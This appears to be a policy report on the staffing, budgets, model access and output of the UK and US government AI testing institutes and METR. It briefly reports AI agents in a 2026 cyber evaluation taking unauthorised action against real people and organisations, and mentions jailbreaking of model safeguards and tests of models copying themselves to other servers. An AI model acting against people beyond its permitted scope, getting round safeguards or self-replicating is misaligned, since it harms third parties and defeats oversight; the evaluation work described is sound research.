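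The first pre-deployment test is the hardest to assess. The Chancellor mentioned it in the 2024 Budget, and Hogarth confirmed in May that the institute had tested a frontier model before its release, but he did not name the model or give the results. The institute published its first pre-release evaluation, a joint one with its US counterpart, more than nine months after this testing began. The early test shows that a company was willing to cooperate, but outsiders cannot judge how good the work was.

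Inspect is easier to judge because anyone can use it. The institute released it ten months after Hogarth's appointment. The first version let testers write prompts, give a model tools, hold long exchanges with it and have another model grade the answers. The institute added a collection of dozens of ready-made tests that November, and in 2025 it added a toolkit for running agents in isolated environments. Giving the software away also let outside researchers find faults and contribute tests, which was useful for a team short of engineers.

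The team's May 2024 results came from tests it ran in April on public models. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. In some areas the models could supply knowledge with both harmful and useful applications, while in others they struggled. Even basic methods got round their safeguards. The tests required no special access, so the results are better evidence of the team's skill than of its relationship with the companies.

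Hogarth also reported that the institute's own agents had ranked among the top three teams on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. This is fairly good evidence that a government group less than a year old could get strong performance out of a model, which is the core of elicitation. However, it is only one benchmark, and the companies with the best models may not have tried hard to win it.

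The institute's work became more varied in 2025. It published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, along with guidance on elicitation and new statistical methods for analysing results. In December, the journal Science published the institute's study of how conversational AI persuades people. The institute's blog carried just over 20 posts in 2024, just over 30 in 2025 and about 40 in the first ten months of 2026. These counts are a crude measure because they include partnership announcements as well as research, but they at least show that output kept growing while staff joined and left.

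The *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of testing. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. In software engineering, models could finish hour-long tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. The length of some cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, and by May 2026 the institute had found that it was doubling even faster.

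These comparisons over time are the best argument for a permanent team, because a temporary group can measure models' abilities once but can't do the years of testing needed to show how quickly they are changing. The size of the rise is less certain than its direction, because the institute's methods improved between 2023 and 2025. Some of the rise may come from better elicitation, unless the institute retested the older models with its newer methods.

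The same caution applies to the finding on safeguards. The time that the institute's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The department described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, though every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. The time depends on the attackers as well as the model. If the team had become more skilled by the second test, the safeguards had improved by more than 40-fold, and if the team was unlucky in that test, they had improved by less.

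The institute made a serious mistake in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the institute found no resulting harm. The institute disclosed the incident itself, and said in October that it had changed its security but still had work to do. Inexperience explains little, because its engineers had spent years on this infrastructure. More likely, isolation that was adequate for earlier agents could not contain newer ones, and the engineering needed continual investment.

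### Access that companies could withhold

In a report on 28 May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that it could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News.

Access improved over the next two years but remained voluntary. In October 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023. The institute tests models both before and after release, and the total does not separate the two. By 2026 it was also seeing reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before answering) from several companies' models and reviewing some companies' safety arguments. In April it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

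The companies had reasons to cooperate. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours that spring, then passed on its findings. He said that the companies try to fix such problems and report back. His account is some evidence that the testing influences what companies do, but he is describing his own team's work, and fixing a weakness is far easier for a company than delaying a release.

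Accounts differ on how much the institute learned about how the models were made. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers received no information about how companies train their leading models, but the institute claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if the companies describe their general methods but withhold the details.

The weakness of a voluntary arrangement became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting the institute test it, although it had given access to similar US organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, said this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Anthropic gave IT Pro no explanation. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the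 institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. But on 25 September, Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The US government had already interrupted access itself in June, when it placed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect barred foreigners from using them. Because the government could overrule companies in this way, an agreement with even a friendly company was of limited use.

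The institute cannot make up for a company withholding a model by hiring more engineers. Its staff can still test models that anyone can download, as they did with China's Kimi K3 in July, improve their tools, or study models that the public already uses. They could not have tested Mythos 5.1 even after its launch, because Anthropic allowed only approved partners to use it, so the institute could not have warned ministers about that model from its own tests.

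Legislation could change this for companies that want to operate in Britain. In August, Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a legal requirement to submit models for testing. The following month, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough. But a British law would have little force against an American export ban.

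### A new department and new leaders

The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, lists the institute among the responsibilities moving there. The institute's website still named the old department in November, but that appears to be out of date. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce, separate from the Taskforce of 2023, to lead the government's AI strategy.

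Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that such a change takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. The move could also weaken the mechanism Irving described, because the officials who had learned to trust the institute with more freedom might no longer be making the decisions.

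On the other hand, the move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. He said he would seek an international agreement on AI at the G20 in 2027, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute's technical judgement evidently reached him, even in a year when it struggled to get access to some of the models.

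The institute's senior team changed a great deal in 2026. Irving left to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to start a non-profit for alignment research there and to keep advising the institute, where he said he had held his favourite job so far. By November the institute was describing Gal as its former research director. Summerfield remained a research director, and Pawan Mudigonda, previously a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had joined him.

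Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September, citing personal circumstances, and became vice-chair. She had led the technical side since May 2024, and from August 2025 she had split her time between the institute and Downing Street, where she was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said she would also take a part-time post at Stanford University.

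The institute also had at least three directors in under two years. Ilott was still director in November 2024. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, held the job by December 2025, and Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken over by early September 2026.

None of this proves Hogarth's point about reorganisations, because Irving and Leung both gave personal reasons for leaving, and two or three years is a normal stay for people who regard the job as a tour of duty. Their departures still matter, because they had been there for most of the institute's growth and were among the people most able to attract others. Some less prominent staff have also left. Wallich went to the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit focused on AI safety, and Antony Declercq, the former head of institutional strategy, went to the research organisation RAND Europe.

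These are only the departures that are easy to see. The institute's website gives its budget and approximate headcount but not how many people have left, so its turnover rate cannot be calculated. The institute could have grown from 30 to 100 people while keeping nearly all of its early members or while replacing most of them.

On 23 November 2026 the institute had no open technical roles. Its only listed vacancy was for an engineer to look after its workplace technology. It may have paused hiring during the move to the Cabinet Office, or filled its posts after advertising several that spring, but a single day's listing isn't enough to tell. It was an odd time to stop hiring, however, because a chief scientist and a chief technology officer had recently left and Irving was publicly urging experienced researchers to come and do his job.

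## The US institute from 2023 to 2026

The United States announced an AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It put the institute inside NIST, an established agency of about 3,400 people that specialises in measurement and technical standards, whereas Britain had built a new unit whose chair reported to the Prime Minister. By November 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations on about an eighth of the British unit's budget. It had also changed its name twice, lost three directors and almost stopped publishing its results.

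### A new team in an old agency

The institute received its first funding, up to $10 million, in March 2024, a month after Elizabeth Kelly became director. Five more leaders joined soon afterwards, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Four of them had backgrounds in government, social science or policy. These four included a former manager of defence research programmes, a political scientist on leave from Stanford, and an official who had run internal operations for 300 Commerce staff.

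The exception was Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety, whose job was to design and run tests for capabilities that might threaten national security. Christiano had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also started the evaluation project that became METR.

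In March 2024, before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They objected partly to the process. The choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Raimondo, and one source said officials had rushed it through without anyone knowing. Staff also objected to Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to the long-term future. They feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity.

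Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment. He told VentureBeat that Biden's executive order on AI had given NIST tasks, including work on chemical and biological weapons, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He also argued on social media that people should celebrate a quick appointment, since the order's deadlines required one. But he sympathised with the scientists. NIST was known for methodical measurement, and testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was new to it.

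The report relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not say how many people had threatened to leave, so the extent of the opposition is unclear. Christiano took the job and still held it in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so any resistance did not force him out. The episode shows a drawback of putting an emergency team inside a scientific agency. NIST's scientists had a reputation to protect, and an appointment that bypassed them looked like a threat to it. The British Taskforce avoided this problem because its department had almost no AI researchers who could object.

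The institute's hiring was a small part of a federal recruitment drive. Lawfare reported that the Biden administration had hired 250 AI practitioners across the government by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 experts in the year to September 2025.

### Probation, dismissals and new names

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, though this did not abolish the institute. Elizabeth Kelly announced her departure in early February, shortly after NIST's director left. The administration did not take the institute's staff to the international AI summit in Paris that month.

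On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15% of its workforce, and that the cuts would gut the institute. The planned cuts covered everyone on probation, which is typically the first year of federal employment, when staff have less protection from dismissal. Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) noted that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new.

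The actual cuts were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, 42 of them in offices that administered semiconductor subsidies and research. An employee quoted in Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) said that two-thirds of the semiconductor programme's staff had gone. Axios (2025) reported that none of the 73 were technical staff. The institute may have lost some policy or operations staff among the other 31, but its engineers and researchers apparently kept their jobs. It is harder to tell how many people resigned or turned down offers after reading that the government was about to close the institute.

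In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He made the institute the AI industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with foreign ones, look for hidden weaknesses in models from rival countries, and oppose foreign rules that it considered burdensome to American companies. The following month, the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, none of them legally binding.

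The institute changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

These changes affected the institute's purpose more than its daily work. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that it had kept testing frontier models throughout. An engineer who built cyber evaluations in 2024 would have had much the same job in 2026. Someone who had joined mainly to reduce the risk of losing control of AI might have been less satisfied, because the new mission named specific threats and competition with China but not loss of control.

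### How the institute hires

By December 2025 the institute was recruiting again. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, it called itself a "startup within government" and sought software engineers, AI researchers, and cyber and biosecurity experts, among others. It also offered guest researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits, which can bring in people without paying them a permanent salary.

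The clearest account of the institute's rules is a 2026 advert in which NIST sought a "Member of Technical Staff", a title more common at AI companies than at federal agencies. The work included developing and running evaluations, building the software behind them, following AI progress in the US and abroad, and briefing officials.

NIST advertised the job under direct-hire authority, which it can use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Under this authority, federal agencies don't rate and rank applicants or give preference to military veterans, as they normally would. NIST refers every applicant who meets the minimum requirements to the official making the choice. Well-qualified federal employees who had lost their jobs elsewhere still had priority.

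Applicants needed at least one year of specialised experience, and a degree could not substitute for it. The work had to be at a level equivalent to grade 12 of the 15-grade federal pay scale, or grade 14 for the more senior version of the job. Relevant work included AI research and building software systems, and unpaid work counted. An engineer without a degree could therefore qualify after a year of writing evaluation tools at the required level. This suits the job, because the skills evaluators need are newer than most university courses.

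Other parts of the hiring process suited the job less well. NIST classified it as information technology, so applicants had to demonstrate the four basic competencies for that occupation, including customer service. Reviewers read only the first two pages of a CV, which is enough for most engineers but might leave out much of a senior researcher's work.

NIST also has its own pay system, which links pay to performance and uses a few broad bands. The technical staff advert covered the same two bands as an earlier one for a research scientist, which offered $120,579 to $195,200 according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. At $1.35 to the pound, the UK institute's top advertised rate of £145,000 is almost the same as the upper figure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, and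 that the institute should attract them for "tours of duty".

The terms suited a temporary job better than a career. NIST could extend the appointment to as long as four years without advertising the job again. It could also require a one-year trial period, after which the employee would lose the job unless someone certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest. The criteria included the agency's needs and the government's goals as well as the employee's performance, so good work alone might not be enough. This was a considerable risk for someone leaving a secure job at a technology company, especially after the threatened dismissals of 2025.

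Staff must also be US citizens, whereas the UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality into technical jobs. The rule excludes many of the foreign researchers at American universities and AI companies, including some who live near the institute's San Francisco office. That office does let the institute hire Americans who don't want to move to Washington.

The American rules therefore made it fairly easy to choose a candidate quickly, but they did much less to widen the pool of applicants or to reassure people that their jobs would last.

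### How many people the budget pays for

Congress gave the institute $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. The institute also received a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that argues for expanding the US institute, therefore put the US institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

The think tank estimated that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year. It multiplied the top advertised salary of $195,200 by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's budget, to cover benefits and the agency's other internal costs. At that rate, $10 million pays for at most 28 people, with nothing left for computing. The estimate is a little rough because it applies one salary to everybody, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. If everyone earned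 the lowest advertised salary instead, the same money would pay for about 46 people, but few of them would be experienced.

An evaluation team also needs computers and outside specialists. The Institute for Progress added 10% to its staff costs for further overheads, then 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. These additions multiply the cost per employee by 1.1 × 1.18, or about 1.3, so the $10 million would pay for about 22 people. At the think tank's ratio of six to ten technical employees per support employee, 19 or 20 of them would do technical work.

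The same calculation shows what the various proposals would buy.

| Annual funding | Source of the figure | People, if all of it went on staff | People, after other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, 2024 to 2026 | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, with half the loan | 42 | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill, 2026 | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress, limited version | 74 | 57 |
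| $27 million | Administration's request for 2027 | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, full version | 240 | 184 |
| $100 million | Figure favoured by the House bill's sponsor | 285 | 220 |

In the $26 million scenario, the institute would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models, write baseline standards and do some research on international competition. It would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

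The $84 million scenario would cover everything in the AI Action Plan that the think tank considered relevant to preparing for advanced AI. It allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards (about 70 people at $350,000 each), $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field (about 39 people), $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with industry (about 29), and $3.5 million to bringing AI expertise into government (about 10). The rest is for support staff, computing and other costs.

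The think tank based these numbers on conversations with leading evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies, including the UK institute. The numbers are a reasonable guide to what a team of a given size would cost, but weaker evidence that the United States needs a team that large, because the need depends on how much of the work other agencies and private evaluators can do.

The administration's budget request for 2027 supports the cost estimate. It would raise the institute's budget by about $16 million, to $27 million, and add 34 posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). That is about $472,000 a post, close to the $454,000 that the Institute for Progress's method gives when it includes computing and other costs. The comparison is rough, because some of the 34 posts may be in NIST's other AI work. The administration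 proposed this increase while also proposing to cut NIST's total budget by more than half, mostly by dropping one-off projects.

Congress considered both smaller and larger sums. A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, would give the institute a basis in law and $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thought the institute would eventually need about $100 million, and a separate bill he had drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan would have authorised that amount. He proposed raising the smaller bill to the same figure but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute needed, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's sources said instead that a House rule limited the bill to $20 million. Congress would still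 have to provide the money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending.

The number of people the institute employs is harder to find. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships, but gives no headcounts. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff. If the UK figure was about 100, the American institute had no more than about 33 people, or five or six per team. In the table, $15 million would also support about 33 people. If Transformer counted more of the UK institute's policy and operations staff, the American total could have been somewhat higher. Guest researchers and people on loan from other agencies would also add to it.

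The funding comparison with Britain depends on whether the loan is counted. The Associated Press used a US budget of $10 million and put it at one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer used $15 million and put the UK's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

### What a small team produced

The institute signed its first formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Its first major results came from two pre-deployment tests with the UK institute. The two institutes published their results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

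Working with the UK institute made particular sense for the US institute. The UK institute had a larger technical team and had already released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, while the US institute had the advantage of being in the companies' home country. Joint testing also let each institute check its results against the other's. The first results appeared about three months after the agreements and nine months after Elizabeth Kelly's appointment, which was quick for a new government body, though both institutes depended on the companies' permission.

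By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let staff test models before and after release and in classified settings. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies also took part in the evaluations, which partly made up for the institute's lack of staff.

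The US institute carried out more than 40 evaluations in the 21 months after the first agreements, or about two a month, which is a lot for a team of perhaps 30. But the count is little indication of how thorough they were, and it can't be compared directly with the UK institute's total, which counts models rather than evaluations.

Some evidence suggests that the British tests were more useful to the companies. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by the American one. This does not prove that the US team missed the problems, because the companies may have left out American findings that were classified or that they considered too sensitive. But it is consistent with the difference in staff, since finding a new way around a model's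 safeguards takes skilled people a long time and the UK institute had many more such people.

The US institute's published assessments of Chinese models are better evidence of its technical ability. For example, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the institute finished its assessment 22 days later. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at the time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model would help develop software for cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison.

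Those conclusions put the Chinese model about six months behind the American ones overall and four months behind in cyber, which is useful to officials deciding on export controls. The institute included uncertainty ranges and described its methods in appendices. It also warned that anyone who ran the model on their own computers could get round the model's safeguards, however well those had performed in the institute's tests. The institute did this careful work without needing access from the developer.

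### The halt in publication

The GLM-5.2 assessment was an exception by then. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Staff could continue testing and share the results inside the government.

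Officials were increasingly concerned that people might use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The order of 2 June called for the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can do may help an attacker choose one, but this does not require withholding every result. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

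The halt was also a sharp change from the administration's own budget request, which two months earlier had included $5 million for the institute's "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models" and for promoting models that protected free speech and American values.

Some of the objections came from Trump's own party. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the institute publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that its reports helped other researchers and had warned businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. He wanted the institute to work with the National Security Agency and did not oppose the agency's new role.

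NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after the letter. Officials may have allowed the release because the model was Chinese and anyone could download it, so the assessment revealed no company's secrets and served the aim of comparing the United States with China. Regular publication did not resume, and in November the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

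This made it harder for outsiders to judge the institute's work, and probably made recruitment harder too. Published research is one of the few rewards a government team can offer someone who has turned down a much higher salary. It also matters to people on a tour of duty, who will soon need to show another employer what they have done.

### Directors who did not last

In April 2026 the institute chose Collin Burns, a well-regarded former Anthropic researcher, as its new director, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) also reported that officials had pushed him out. Mitchell described the decision as a change of plan, and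 a correction to her article withdrew an earlier statement that he would leave the institute altogether.

Most people with experience of frontier models gained it at a handful of companies. If a former employee can lose a government job because of a dispute with one of these companies, the government loses some of its best candidates for reasons unrelated to their ability. Others may not apply, particularly if they would have to resign and sell shares first.

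Chris Fall replaced Burns. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science but had not come from an AI company. He resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, though an official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer who had become head of NIST that spring, took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

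The institute's position in Washington was weak, perhaps partly because it had no permanent director. It had only a minor role in the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's models that June, although its staff had apparently tested one of them days earlier. In July the White House left it out of a new programme for reporting cyber vulnerabilities, even though its parent department took part.

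### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the government made decisions on AI.

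On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the administration had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. The formal structure seems not to have changed. At the end of September, NIST's careers page still described the institute as reporting directly to the NIST director.

Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could make the institute's findings political. Staff might soften or withhold a result that embarrassed an American company or contradicted the President's policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also worried that treating safety as a national security matter would encourage secrecy and draw attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Informal reporting adds to the problem because Congress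 and the public cannot easily tell who gave an instruction.

Others thought that the institute would gain prominence and perhaps money. It had not achieved much influence from inside NIST, and a technically excellent report does little good if the people deciding whether to restrict a model never read it. The British institute offers some support for this view. Transformer described it as having more influence across government than the American institute, and cited its staff's close links with government, such as a chief technology officer who also advised the Prime Minister.

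So far, there is more evidence that the institute has lost independence than that it has gained influence. Cairncross was one of the officials who had told the institute to stop publishing, and staff would now answer to him. There is no comparable example of the new arrangement changing a decision about a model. It still could, and the institute might gain influence in private while losing the ability to speak publicly. A published assessment unfavourable to a leading American company would be an early sign of independence.

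The institute could not grow in the meantime. On 30 September 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, all six of its teams were listed as not hiring, though managers may have been waiting for the next budget. The administration had requested money for 34 more posts, but in November the Associated Press still reported the institute's allocation as $10 million a year.

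## METR

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It pays engineers far more than either government institute does and, unlike the American one, can hire foreigners. Even so, it had only about 35 employees in 2026. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, attributed this to a shortage of suitable people rather than a shortage of money.

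### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano ran ARC, a small theory organisation, before he joined the US institute. ARC hired Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, to explore independent testing of the most advanced models, according to the announcement reproduced in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*.

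ARC Evals ran its first tests that year under informal arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a later METR job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. It tested whether early versions of Claude and GPT-4 could copy themselves to other servers and obtain more computing power without human help, and concluded that these versions could not.

The test had more influence than its result. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would check for the same ability, and METR credited its own work for this when it advertised for an engineering lead. The claim is plausible because few others were running such tests at the time, though METR had reason to describe its record generously to potential recruits.

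ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would become independent and took the name METR on 4 December, according to METR's *Updates*. In April 2024, Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes moved to head of research. By 2026, Barnes was running the organisation again.

### A team that roughly doubled

METR has given its size in several ways over the years, mostly in job adverts, so the figures need some care.

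| Date | Number | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2023 | 3 | Engineering team only |
| Around May 2024 | About 12 | Technical staff |
| By September 2024 | About 20 | Everyone |
| By September 2026 | About 35 | All employees |
| 22 November 2026 | 27 | Names listed as technical staff |
| 24 November 2026 | 25 | Names listed as technical staff |

In 2023 METR had a separate research team as well as its three engineers, so its technical staff did not grow from three to 12 in a few months. The figure of 20 in METR's *Head of Operations* advert includes managers and support staff. Two names disappeared from METR's list of technical staff within two days in November 2026, and it is unclear whether those people had left.

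That list also omits people who do technical work, such as Hjalmar Wijk, the chief scientist. Adding the seven operations staff METR named on 24 November to the 25 technical staff gives 32. Leaders and policy staff would bring the total to 35 or a little more, which fits the figure that Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* took from Business Insider.

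METR's technical staff therefore roughly doubled in two and a half years, while the UK institute's more than tripled. METR's systems grew much faster than its staff. In late 2023 it needed to run a hundred agents at once, each in its own isolated virtual machine. By 2026 it wanted an engineer who could manage many thousands of containers (a lighter form of isolated environment) at once. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one agent may use several containers, but the engineering work had clearly grown a great deal.

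### Paid tests, short trials and visas

METR chooses people mainly by giving them work to do, according to its March 2026 advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. In its general application form, METR (2026) described one to three work tests and one or two interviews. The first test took less than 45 minutes for some jobs and up to three hours for others. METR paid candidates for any test it expected to last more than an hour.

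The form also described a trial period, ideally of one to four weeks. By December 2026 the trial usually lasted about two days, and METR paid candidates for it and covered their travel. An employer would learn more about someone by working with them for a month, but few people with a good job can take a month off to try another. The shorter trial probably makes it easier to recruit people who already work at AI companies.

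Foreign recruits can get a work visa more easily through METR than through most American employers. The United States limits the number of H-1B visas, which let employers bring in skilled workers, and most employers must enter a lottery for them. METR is exempt because it is a non-profit. It tells applicants for technical jobs that it can probably sponsor them, although it strongly prefers people who will come to its Berkeley office.

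METR's requirements have varied considerably between jobs. For a 2023 opening, the engineering lead had to be good at technical design and concerned about AI disempowering humanity, while machine learning experience was an advantage but not required. For a 2026 opening, the infrastructure engineer had to have at least eight years of professional experience with cloud systems, but knowledge of AI safety was optional.

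Designing evaluations requires more specialised experience. In 2024 METR started building tests of whether AI agents could do AI research, and said its main bottleneck was finding staff with substantial experience in such research. Xodarap (2024) reposted the appeal in *METR is hiring ML Research Engineers and Scientists*. Someone who has never trained a large model would struggle to judge which parts of the work are hard or whether an agent's improvement is real. An emergency team could therefore probably hire infrastructure engineers from ordinary technology companies, but would have to compete with AI companies for people to design the tests.

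### Pay without shares

METR's advertised pay has risen quickly, especially at the lower end.

| Advert | Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2023 | Engineering lead | $250,000–$400,000 |
| By May 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| By May 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–$365,000 |
| December 2025 and March 2026 | Research engineer or scientist | $250,000–$450,000 |
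| June 2026 | Member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 |
| August 2026 | Cyberforensics specialist | $402,048–$578,583 |

The bottom of the salary range in METR's adverts for research engineers rose by 39% between 2024 and March 2026, and the top rose by 7%. Part of the increase may be because the later job was more senior. The 2024 advert required significant experience of Python or machine learning engineering and some familiarity with language models, whereas by 2026 METR wanted people who could lead large projects from start to finish. But both ends of the range rose by more than another 10% by June, and METR was willing to pay exceptional researchers much more. In December 2025, METR offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, according to its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*.

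The lowest salary in the June range was about 46% higher than the highest that either government institute had advertised for technical staff. METR described its pay as competitive with San Francisco Bay Area technology jobs, excluding equity. That exclusion is large because an early employee's shares in a successful AI company can be worth far more than their salary, and METR, as a non-profit, cannot offer shares.

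METR appears able to afford many more people. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. At $394,000 each, the middle of the June range, salaries for all 35 employees would cost about $14 million a year, so the new money would cover them for about five years. Computing, benefits and contractors would shorten that but still leave room to hire. Less than a year earlier, METR had been seeking about $5 million for each of its three main research programmes.

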